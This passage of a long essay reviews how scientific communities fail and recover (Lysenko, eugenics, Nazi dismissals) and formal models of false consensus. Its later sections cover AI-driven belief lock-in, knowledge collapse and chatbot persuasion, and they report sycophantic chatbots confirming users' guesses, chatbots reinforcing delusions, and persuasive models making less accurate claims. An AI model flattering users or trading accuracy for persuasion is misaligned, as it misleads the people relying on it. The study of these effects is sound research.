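Control over appointments fits the recovery times better than any other factor in the table. Soviet physicists mostly kept control of their institutes and had little to rebuild, while Lysenko's followers chose and trained biologists for sixteen years. Poland is an exception, because the authorities controlled appointments there too but the field revived quickly, probably because seven years is too short to replace a generation of teachers. Countries differ in many other ways, so the best evidence comes from within Germany, where departments were under the same government for the same twelve years but lost different numbers of scientists.

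Independent tests and refuges helped, but some communities recovered without them. Polish biologists dropped Lysenko's doctrine without any decisive experiment. Every Soviet harvest for thirty years could have tested the doctrine, but this made little difference because farmers reported the results to people who needed good news. A test helps once people independent of the doctrine's supporters can run it and publish the result. A refuge helps most if its members can teach, since a researcher without students preserves a method for only one career.

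Every community in the table had a community outside it that the pressure didn't reach, so having one can't explain why some recovered faster than others. It may still have been essential to recovery. Soviet biologists in 1965 could read decades of foreign genetics, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to rediscover it. We can't tell from these cases what happens when a pressure reaches every community at once.

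Max von Laue's speech in 1933 and Andrei Sakharov's in 1964 probably mattered less than they seem to in hindsight. Von Laue spoke when Johannes Stark was already making enemies among the Nazis, and Sakharov spoke when most of the Academy had long opposed Lysenko. Refuting the doctrine also did less than one might expect. David Heron exposed the circular reasoning in eugenics twenty-six years before the Eugenics Record Office closed, and the audit of Lysenko's farm came after his fall. Losing buildings mattered little in the long run, since bombed German departments had caught up by 1961.

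These conclusions rest on ten cases and seven features, so at least one feature was likely to fit the outcomes by chance. The cases are also not independent, because Moscow was behind five of them and Berlin behind two. "Recovery" also means different things in different rows. In Poland it means that one department opened, and in Germany that the number of papers returned to the expected level.

The choice of cases probably makes recovery look more common than it is. These cases are famous, and an episode usually becomes famous because somebody later recovered enough to write about it. Communities that disappeared along with their records left nobody to do that. Their absence would also make refuges and outside communities look more widespread than they were. Formal models can help here by testing whether the pattern makes sense as a mechanism.

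### How a false theory survives through appointments

The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat built a model of appointments in which a false theory can win even though its supporters are no more biased than their rivals. The model was inspired by experiments in Chicago in the 1950s and 1960s, in which entomologists put two species of flour beetle in jars of flour and expected the fitter one to take over. One species always died out, but sometimes it was the fitter one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species got ahead tended to stay ahead.

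Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, replace the beetles with senior scientists and the eggs with candidates for permanent posts. One of two theories is better, but nobody knows which. Scientists keep the theory their teacher held. A randomly chosen senior scientist judges each candidate with some homophily, a tendency to favour people who share one's beliefs.

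Let σ be the share of senior scientists who hold the better theory. Unbiased judges would mistakenly reject a candidate who holds the better theory with probability α, and accept one who holds the worse theory with probability β. The field's *power* is 1 − β, the probability that unbiased judges reject a candidate who holds the worse theory. The better theory leads to better work on average, so α is smaller than 1 − β.

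A bias of size ε changes how often judges make these mistakes. Judges who hold the better theory make both less often, by a factor of 1 − ε, and judges who hold the worse theory make both more often, by a factor of 1 + ε. Averaged over all judges, the factor is

*m* = σ(1 − ε) + (1 − σ)(1 + ε) = 1 + ε(1 − 2σ)

Candidates with the better theory therefore get posts with probability 1 − α*m*, and candidates with the worse theory with probability β*m*. Both camps train students and retire at the same rates, so the better theory gains ground only if 1 − α*m* is greater than β*m*, which means

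(α + β) × *m* < 1

The factor *m* is largest, at 1 + ε, when almost nobody senior holds the better theory. If (α + β)(1 + ε) is no more than 1, the better theory wins from any starting share above zero. If it is more than 1, the better theory wins only if it starts above the threshold

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

Suppose unbiased judges would reject 40 percent of candidates who hold the better theory, and so accept 60 percent, but would accept only 50 percent of those who hold the worse one. Without bias, the better theory slowly takes over. With a bias of 0.2, it grows only if more than about 22 percent of senior scientists hold it. If 10 percent do, *m* is 1.16, so its candidates succeed 53.6 percent of the time and their rivals 58 percent. The better theory's share shrinks, which leaves it with fewer judges and lowers its candidates' chances further. If 30 percent hold it,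 its candidates succeed 56.8 percent of the time and their rivals 54 percent, so its share grows.

Waiting doesn't help a theory that is below the threshold. Giving the whole field more money doesn't help either, because both camps would train more students and the theory would decline faster. Greater power can reverse the decline. In the example, raising it from 50 to 54 percent is just enough when 10 percent of senior scientists hold the better theory, and raising it to 57 percent would be enough from any share above zero.

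Akerlof and Michaillat conclude that only more powerful tests can rescue an entrenched field. This follows if the bias is a fixed part of human nature and nobody joins from outside. Under the same equations, though, the theory in the example would also recover if the bias fell from 0.2 to below 0.14, or if the field hired enough outsiders to raise the theory's share above 22 percent. The recovery of Soviet genetics was closer to hiring outsiders. A change of leaders let people from the refuges take posts again, and a careful check of Lysenko's results came later.

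The model also helps explain why surviving people matter so much. If no scientists still hold the better theory, it cannot recover, however good the tests become. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), an earlier version of the work, avoids this by letting a few students defect from their teachers' theory, so a small minority survives every defeat and can grow when the tests improve. In that version, though, even perfect tests cannot rescue a theory with very few supporters if the old guard's bias is strong enough. The worse theory can also win without any bias if its supporters train enough extra students. With the error rates in the example, the tipping point would be 1.2 times as many students. Lysenko's followers had a far larger advantage than that after 1948.

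A sponsor can exploit the same process without bribing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which an industry biases a field just by advancing the careers of researchers whose honest work already suits its interests.

### Bloodletting and radical mastectomy

The two medical cases in the 2018 paper concern doctors who had evidence and did not use it. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled in the first four days of illness with those bled on days five to nine. The early group's death rate was 76 percent higher. Thirty years later John Hughes Bennett reported no deaths among 105 pneumonia patients he had treated in Edinburgh without bleeding. More than a third had died there when bleeding was the standard treatment. William Osler's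 leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting for robust patients in 1909, and later editions repeated the advice until 1942.

In 1892 William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy in the United States, an operation for breast cancer that was far more debilitating than the alternatives. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic showing that it saved no more lives than simpler surgery. In 1968 surgeons still chose it in 86 percent of breast cancer operations. They fiercely opposed a randomized trial, and the editor of the American Cancer Society's journal compared deciding individual patients' treatment by such trials to "scientific Russian roulette". The trial's results, published in 1981, confirmed Crile's finding.

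According to Akerlof and Michaillat, senior doctors in both cases promoted people for performing the existing treatment well. A young surgeon became a breast cancer surgeon by doing good radical mastectomies, so evidence against the operation had no effect on who joined the profession. In a summary for general readers, *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat adds that nineteenth-century physicians thought treating a patient according to statistics about strangers was a failure of duty.

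The cases fit the model, but it would be hard to find one that did not, because "power" covers both a lack of good tests and a refusal to use them. Almost any long delay therefore counts as low power. Louis's evidence was also weaker than it looks. Patients bled on day five had already survived the first four days, so they would have died less often than the early group even if bleeding did nothing. Doctors therefore had some reason to doubt Louis, but much less reason to ignore Bennett.

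In two more convincing cases, both from outside medicine, good tests were missing. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun won few supporters between its publication in 1543 and Galileo's telescopic observations after 1609, which the old astronomy could not easily explain. The Boston lawyer Uriel Crocker argued in 1887 that an economy can produce more than people are able and willing to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists ignored it until the Great Depression.

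The model's least realistic assumption is that scientists never change their minds. Nikolai Turbin took over a dismissed geneticist's department in 1948 and attacked Lysenko four years later. Polish biologists abandoned Lysenko's doctrine together in about a year, far too quickly for retirements to explain the change.

### How a false consensus holds or collapses

The economist Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification may explain such sudden changes. Kuran asked why almost nobody, including the people who carried them out, foresaw the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe. He argued that people who hide their opinions cannot tell how many others are hiding the same ones. Each person weighs the risk of speaking against the discomfort of lying, and the risk falls as more people speak.

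Suppose ten scientists all privately reject an official doctrine. Each will say so once a certain number of colleagues have already done so, and these numbers, their thresholds, are

1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

None of the ten scientists is willing to speak first, so they all stay silent, and a visitor would count ten supporters of the doctrine right up until the consensus collapses. The collapse begins when the doctrine's patron dies and one of the two boldest scientists becomes willing to speak alone. The other still has a threshold of 1, so she speaks once one person has. The next scientist needs two speakers and the one after needs three, and soon all ten have spoken.

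In a neighbouring field the thresholds are

1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Everyone in the second field also rejects the doctrine, and the only difference from the first field is that one person waits for two others to speak instead of one. When the patron dies, the boldest scientist speaks, but everyone else is still waiting for at least one more person to do so. The lone dissenter is easy to punish, and the consensus may last indefinitely. A survey of public statements before the patron's death could not have told the two fields apart.

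A false consensus can also become real over time. Suppose the scientist with a threshold of 3 in the first field retires, and a younger one who learned only the official doctrine takes the post. When the patron dies, three people speak, but the next needs four others to have spoken first, so the collapse stops. Kuran argued that this happens to whole societies, because people who never hear an objection in public eventually stop thinking of it in private. This may be why seven years of Lysenko's doctrine in Poland did so much less damage than sixteen in the Soviet Union.

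Some institutions let people dissent without going first. With a secret ballot, like the one in which the Soviet Academy rejected Lysenko's deputy, people in effect no longer need to see others dissent before they will. A joint letter, like the one against Lysenko in 1955, also helps, because people who sign late can see how many others already have.

Kuran's account predicts little about any particular field because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. It can explain a collapse afterwards, but it can explain the absence of one equally well. It does predict that collapses will surprise people and that former supporters will claim they never believed, which makes their memories poor evidence.

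Silence can also come from an information cascade, in which people sincerely adopt an error because they learn from what others say. Kevin Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn looks at three marbles in private, then announces which colour they think is more common. Someone who sees two blue marbles and one red, but has just heard three people announce "red", should reasonably say "red" as well. Everyone later in line will reason the same way, even if most of the marbles are blue. Groups in laboratory experiments make roughly this mistake. To correct it, people would need to show each other their marbles. Promising them safety would not help, because nobody is lying.

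Fear and imitation can also combine. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model in which people share opinions instead of evidence and like to agree with their neighbours. In the model, people's stated opinions carry especially little information when everyone is linked to one central person. People say what they think more often when each has only a few neighbours.

### When fast sharing does harm

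*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) showed that sharing all the evidence at once, the obvious cure for a false consensus caused by hidden evidence, can itself cause one. In Zollman's example, four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who think it is probably better test it, and by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results. If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. None of them now thinks the new treatment is worth trying, so nobody will collect the data that could correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 percent, and she would have run another test.

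The chance of such bad luck is 16 percent in this example. Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers, who saw results only from the researchers they were linked to. Communities where everyone saw everyone's results reached a conclusion fastest but were wrong most often. The slowest and most reliable communities were rings, in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results.

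The effect turned out to be fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) pointed out that Zollman had made the problem extremely hard, because the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger communities gained little from the ring even on Zollman's hard problem. With 100 researchers, the ring led to the right answer 100 percent of the time and full sharing 99.12 percent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and full sharing took 20.

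The ring works because it keeps some people testing the less popular option for longer. Other arrangements can do this without hiding results. Researchers can be cautious about switching, or occasionally try the option they think is worse. In models where they do either, communities that share everything do better than those with few links. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five ways of preventing hasty agreement and found that the gains in accuracy often required a great deal of time and other resources. Restricting contact can also be harmful when someone is trying to mislead the community. In another model by Holman and Bruner, doctors with more links to each other were better protected against colleagues paid by a drug company.

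Evidence from real groups gives Zollman's idea some support. In several experiments, groups searching for a good solution to a hard problem did better when members saw less of each other's work. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) reports that published findings from tight groups of repeated collaborators using similar methods held up less often than findings from many independent laboratories. But such groups share people and methods as well as results, so fast communication may not be the cause. In a simulation in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake of Uncertain Science* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025), a highly connected scientific community made an unbiased public less likely to favour the correct theory.

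The useful part of Zollman's result is that a community can recover only if somebody keeps working on the alternative. Researchers at Gatersleben and Novosibirsk did this for genetics while reading the foreign literature. None of the historical fields went wrong because honest researchers shared too much. Isolation can be ruinous, as it was in Spain, which barred its students from most foreign universities.

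Whether a community recovers also depends on what its members tell each other. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates scientists choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of burning, one in which burning things release a substance called phlogiston and one in which they combine with oxygen. Half the scientists could observe how much gas a burning substance took up, which fits both theories, and half could observe its change in weight, which fits only the oxygen theory. When they told each other only what each theory led them to expect, the gas observers went on favouring phlogiston. When they also told each other how strongly the evidence favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen. The colleagues of Soviet wheat breeders who used genetics but credited Michurin were in a similar position to the gas observers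 in the first case, because they saw good wheat but didn't learn which theory had produced it.

### Merton's norms and Longino's conditions

The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1942 that science depends on four norms. Universalism means judging claims and people by impersonal standards, and communism means treating findings as common property. Disinterestedness means that institutions keep self-interest in check, and organized scepticism means that the community scrutinizes every claim.

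Of Merton's norms, universalism has the strongest support from the historical cases. It requires judging theories regardless of who proposed them and keeping careers open to talent. "German physics" openly rejected the first requirement by judging theories by their proponents' ancestry, and it failed. The dismissals of 1933 violated the second requirement and did the lasting damage. German professors had defended universalism for theories but gave it up for their colleagues.

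Organized scepticism was also missing or blocked in every corrupted field, though this is almost true by definition. The evidence for common ownership is mixed. Secrecy protected the eugenics office's index cards and many psychologists' data from criticism, but Soviet computer specialists did well behind military secrecy. Individual disinterestedness matters least, because a critic with a motive is still useful as long as other people can check the criticism. Heron was right about the American data, even though he worked for a rival laboratory and wanted to protect his own version of eugenics. Soviet physicists used the arms race to shelter geneticists.

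Longino's four conditions are venues for criticism, beliefs that change in response to it, public standards, and an equal claim to a hearing. Venues alone did little good. Critics of eugenics could publish freely, and the Soviet state printed the 1948 speeches defending genetics, but in both cases the people in charge did not have to respond. The cases therefore support Longino's second condition more than the first.

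Public standards were also weaker than they sound. Psychologists had a clear standard, the 5 percent threshold for significance, but it misled them for decades because there were too many ways to reach it. Equal authority mattered most where a doctrine harmed people outside the field. Carrie Buck's lawyer was a friend of the other side, so nobody in court spoke for her, and the judges never heard how weak the evidence about her family was.

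Both lists leave out a community's ability to replace its good critics. Merton's universalism requires fair appointments, but a fair committee can still judge talent poorly. After the war, Göttingen's mathematicians could have published everything, answered every objection and considered every applicant equally, and still lacked the colleagues who had once attracted and recognized the best applicants.

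## How beliefs could lock in between people and AI systems

In every historical case, some other community was free of the corrupting pressure. A widely used AI system could remove that safeguard, because people in every field and country may consult the same system, and its developers may train it on what those people write. Two formal models describe how the damage could then become permanent. In one, people stop responding to evidence they still have, while in the other they stop producing the knowledge that would show them their errors.

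### Counting the same evidence again

Suppose a woman tells an AI system that a certain remedy works. The developers train the next version on conversations like hers, and when she asks the new version about the remedy, it agrees with her. If she takes this for an independent opinion, she becomes more confident without having learned anything. A later version then learns from her increased confidence.

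*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models this feedback loop. One AI system and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, and at each step each of them makes a new measurement with some random error. Each person's private estimate is the average of their own measurements, while their combined belief also takes in the AI's latest belief. The AI's belief in turn takes in everyone's combined beliefs, but the people do not talk to one another.

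Each belief comes with a stated confidence, and one measurement adds one unit of it. Before using someone else's belief, an agent multiplies its confidence by a trust weight. A weight of 0 means ignoring the belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The AI gives each person the weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI the weight λ₂. Confidence then grows as follows:

person's confidence at step *t* + 1 = (*t* + 1) + λ₂ × AI's confidence at step *t*

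AI's confidence at step *t* + 1 = (*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1)λ₁ × person's confidence at step *t*

The term *t* + 1 counts the agent's own measurements so far. Putting one equation into the other shows that a round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, each echo is fainter than the last, and everyone's combined belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last. The threshold is therefore

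(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 users and one AI, *N* is 101. If each side gives the other a weight of 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Beliefs still approach the truth at that point, but people are more confident than their evidence justifies. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the combined beliefs settle on a wrong number.

Above the threshold, early errors persist because the loop multiplies confidence, while a person's own measurements add to it at a steady rate. With a product of 1.21, fifty round trips multiply the confidence that people reported at the start by almost 14,000. Those trips take 100 steps, in which a person makes only 100 new measurements. After that, new measurements hardly change the combined belief, so it keeps whatever random error the early measurements contained.

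As printed, the theorem states that people's private estimates miss the truth. This must be a slip in the notation, because an average of more and more measurements converges on the truth whatever the AI does, and the proof in the appendix is about the combined belief. Above the threshold, everyone in the model has excellent private evidence, but their combined belief still misses the truth.

In the equations, the lock-in also lasts only as long as people trust the AI, because they rebuild their combined belief at each step from their private estimate and the AI's report. If they stopped trusting the AI, they would return to their private estimates at once. Real people would find this harder, since few keep a separate record of what they had worked out for themselves.

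The result also depends on people and the AI not knowing where each other's beliefs came from. In the model, each treats the other's view as independent of its own. If both could subtract the evidence they had already counted, each piece would count only once, however many times it passed between them.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn to discount repeated evidence. They gave two small models sets of reports and labeled each report as a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one. After ordinary training, eight repeats of old evidence shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. Training that penalized the models for reacting to repeats cut the shift by about 90 percent, and the models still responded to new observations.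 But this worked because every report came with a record of its origin, which most of what people tell each other or a chatbot lacks.

Keeping AI-written text out of the training data would not solve the problem. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that an AI system may already have shaped what people think before they write it down. Text that people write themselves may therefore still not be independent of AI.

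If the weights stay fixed as *N* grows, a large user base makes the threshold easy to cross. With 100 million users, weights above 0.0001 would be enough. But the AI could instead give its users' average the weight of a single person. Then λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* acknowledges that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Nobody has measured these weights for a real system.

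The locked-in error may also be small. The random errors of 100 people mostly cancel out, so the group could settle very close to the truth. The danger is greater when many people start with the same mistake and better evidence arrives later. For example, many doctors thought that acid caused ulcers before researchers identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as a cause.

### How well the evidence supports the loop

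The paper first tested the idea on simulated people. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played both 100 people with opinions on a controversial topic and an expert they consulted. The expert's views came from the group. On all four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

The instructions probably encouraged this, because they described the expert as knowledgeable, specified how far the simulated people should trust it, and required them to take an unambiguous stance. The simulated people never received new evidence, so the experiment could show opinions converging but not whether they would resist correction.

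The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. Among concepts about morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

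They also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

This is weak evidence for lock-in. The study measured the topics people raise, and people can raise fewer topics without changing their opinions. Diversity may have dropped because people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or found new uses for an updated model. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain what caused the drop. Even a firm result would not show whether the remaining ideas had become harder to dislodge.

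*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It compared WildChat with conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that their users differed so much that conclusions from WildChat may not apply to the average person. It also found that individuals mostly keep to their habits, so a trend across all users may partly reflect changes in who is using the system rather than individuals' ideas narrowing.

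There is better evidence that a person and a chatbot influence each other within a conversation. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. A model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. Over time, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. But these people were an extreme group, and the loop ran through a conversation, without retraining. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno wrote in June 2026 that the full loop, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the next system, was still unstudied.

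### When personal advice erodes shared knowledge

People caught in the loop protect a false belief from their own evidence. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models something closer to lost capacity. In its model, a community can end up knowing nothing even though the AI gives good advice and leads nobody to believe anything false.

The model includes both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient. The model assumes that knowing the patient's symptoms is useless without the general knowledge. When the doctor works through a case, she learns about the patient, which benefits her, and adds a little to medical knowledge, which benefits all later doctors.

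The stock of general knowledge, *X*, measures how precisely the community understands the world. It changes from one generation to the next according to

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *A*ₜ) + *d*

Here *A* is what the present generation's learning adds, and *d* is how much the world changes before the next generation. Without new learning, the stock loses value as new diseases and treatments appear. If *X* is 4, *A* is 1 and *d* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If *A* falls permanently to 0.5, the stock settles at about 2.9. If *A* falls permanently to zero, the stock drops to 3.3, 2.9 and 2.5 over the next three generations and keeps falling toward zero.

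When an AI already gives good advice about a patient, the doctor has less reason to work through the case. Her decisions may be better than before, so saving the effort makes sense for her own results. But that effort also produced general knowledge, so the stock of general knowledge, *A*, falls. The next generation then gains less from effort and learns even less, because details about a patient are less useful to someone who understands less medicine.

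Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the basic model the critical elasticity is 4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4 percent. When the stock is already small, a stock half as large takes only a quarter of the effort to maintain. At an elasticity of 4, people also cut their effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the smaller stock. At an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

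Below the critical value, more accurate advice lowers the community's stock of knowledge but never destroys it, and withdrawing the AI would let the stock recover. Above the critical value, the community has a tipping point. A stock above that point settles at a high level, while a stock below it shrinks to nothing. More accurate advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet. If advice becomes more accurate than that, the stock always collapses, however much the community knew at the start.

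The damage becomes irreversible if the stock of general knowledge falls below the tipping point that would exist even without AI. Withdrawing the AI would then be too late, because general knowledge would be so poor that too few people would find learning worthwhile. Göttingen's mathematicians had a similar problem after 1945, when the dismissals had ended but the colleagues who would have attracted good successors were gone.

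### How likely a collapse is

The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity. The figure of 4 also depends on how learning adds to the shared stock. In one extension, where a person's contribution grows only with the square root of effort, the elasticity would have to exceed 8 before collapse became self-sustaining.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that professional norms, curiosity and institutional obligations can keep people learning when the immediate reward for it falls. Medical schools, for instance, require years of study whatever software hospitals use. *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a response to the paper, objects that the paper assumes people within a generation are identical and generations do not overlap. In reality, older people teach younger ones, and some people enjoy learning more than others.

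These objections matter because a few committed people can preserve a good deal. In the numerical example, if a minority kept adding a tenth of the original amount regardless of what others did, the stock would settle at about 1.4, roughly a third of its old level. That would be a serious loss, but it would leave something to rebuild from. Overlapping generations help only if the older one has students, as the shortage of genetics teachers in East Germany showed.

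### Less precise advice and better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI advice can make people better off in the long run, while very accurate advice eventually makes them worse off. One remedy is therefore to add random noise to the advice to make it less accurate. If the stock of knowledge is low, a regulator would first block all such advice until knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit its accuracy. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes this as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (systems that can act on a person's behalf), followed by a permanent cap.

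This would be hard to justify to a patient, who would get deliberately worse advice so that later patients could benefit. People could also use an unrestricted system in another country. A regulator would have to know where the tipping point is, which nobody does.

The paper's other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, so that each person's discoveries reach more people. In the model, this always raises long-run welfare and makes collapse less likely, without depriving anyone of good advice. But the accuracy of AI advice that a large community can tolerate without collapse grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so going from a thousand people to a million would only about double it.

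People could also keep learning for themselves when an AI's answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy an AI that tracks the population's average. Easy copying alone did not make the population better off, because copiers depend on other people's learning. The population did benefit when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This seems more practical than a cap, but it requires people to notice the failure and still know how to learn without the AI.

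### What AI discoveries change

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This no longer holds in mathematics, where AI systems settled famous open problems in 2026. The paper has an extension for this case, in which AI-generated data adds a fixed amount, *s*, to the stock in every generation:

1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *A*ₜ + *s*) + *d*

With *s* above zero, the stock can no longer fall to zero, even if people stop learning. More accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and lowers the stock, though a large enough *s* could more than offset this. So in mathematics, the 2026 discoveries rule out the total collapse that the basic model allows.

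They are less informative about fields where checking is slow. The paper predicts that AI-generated data will add real knowledge mainly where a machine can verify the result, as in games and formal proofs. Medical and political claims have no such quick check, and unchecked output may do harm if it returns to the training data. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models people who choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it. In the model, the AI's output can lose accuracy and diversity as the AI trains on its own earlier output, and people can end up worse off.

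AI may also help people find and combine what others have learned. In another of the paper's extensions, which allows for this, very accurate advice still drives the stock towards zero unless pooling improves fast enough as the advice becomes more accurate. How fast pooling improves in practice is an open question.

A larger stock of results also does not guarantee that a community can correct its errors. The equation counts a discovery by AI the same as one by a person, but a person who makes a discovery usually learns how to judge the next claim. If AI supplied most new knowledge, *X* could rise while fewer people could find mistakes in it.

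### A separate AI for each camp

People might never converge on one AI system. Political and religious groups could each adopt an AI that shares their outlook and defends it. The most accurate system might be unpopular because it would sometimes contradict everyone, and its rivals could teach their users to distrust it. Groups might still agree on questions that events soon settle, such as next month's prices, while disagreeing more and more about everything else. Committed users would be much more expensive to win over, so developers would compete hardest for undecided people, and eventually few of them would remain.

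Even a perfectly rational user could become locked into a belief this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a person who tells a chatbot her guess and receives examples chosen to fit it. If she assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world, she becomes more certain of her guess whether or not it is true, and gets no closer to the truth.

A personal assistant might also slow change without taking sides. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an assistant that learns a user's values from past behaviour and draws the user back towards them. When conditions change steadily, the user's values lag behind by

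(1/*w*) × (1 + *a*/*r*) steps

where *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, *a* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *r* is how fast it updates its picture of the user. With the paper's standard settings of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant. The user keeps adapting, so this is delay rather than lock-in. But people in the model go on relying on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date, and flattery makes the disagreement harder to notice. The model also assumes that some values suit present conditions best, which is a debatable way to judge a change in values.

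Personalization could keep people different from one another while making each of them slower to change. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors and found that a fully personalized writing assistant left about three times as much diversity among them as one that adapted only to the group as a whole.

The lock-in threshold shows a similar trade-off. If 100 users split into ten groups of ten, each with its own AI, equal trust weights must exceed about 0.32 instead of 0.1 to cause lock-in. The higher threshold makes smaller groups safer, but people may well trust an AI that shares their outlook more than one built for everybody. If a small group does lock in, its error will typically be about three times as large, because ten people's early mistakes cancel less completely than a hundred people's.

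A split is probably the easier of the two outcomes to reverse, because somebody still holds the rival belief. Political division preserved science in this way in early modern Europe. Readers in Catholic countries could eventually get foreign books because some of them still wanted them, but an AI that taught its users to distrust outsiders would remove that demand.

Dividing AI systems by subject could keep some variety without giving each political camp an AI that defends its views. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one AI that pools everyone's beliefs with several that each draw on people who know a particular topic. When the single system retrains quickly on beliefs it has already influenced, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different kinds of society. The specialized systems do improve learning,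 and replacing them with the single one makes people worse informed on at least one topic. The comparison assumes that each specialized system learns mainly from people who know its subject, which an AI built to please one political camp would not do.

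## Experiments on AI persuasion and reliance

The lock-in and knowledge-collapse models depend on how far people trust an AI and how much less they think for themselves when one is available. Nobody has measured either for a whole population, but experimenters have measured related effects in individuals, usually over a few minutes. A community's ability to correct itself depends less on the size of such an effect than on whether it fades and whether the person can notice and undo it.

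### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Participants ended up about 9 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

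How a model was refined and instructed mattered more than its size. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidates. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point.

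Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. But the more checkable claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. In fact-checking, 81 percent of all claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to supply facts and evidence.

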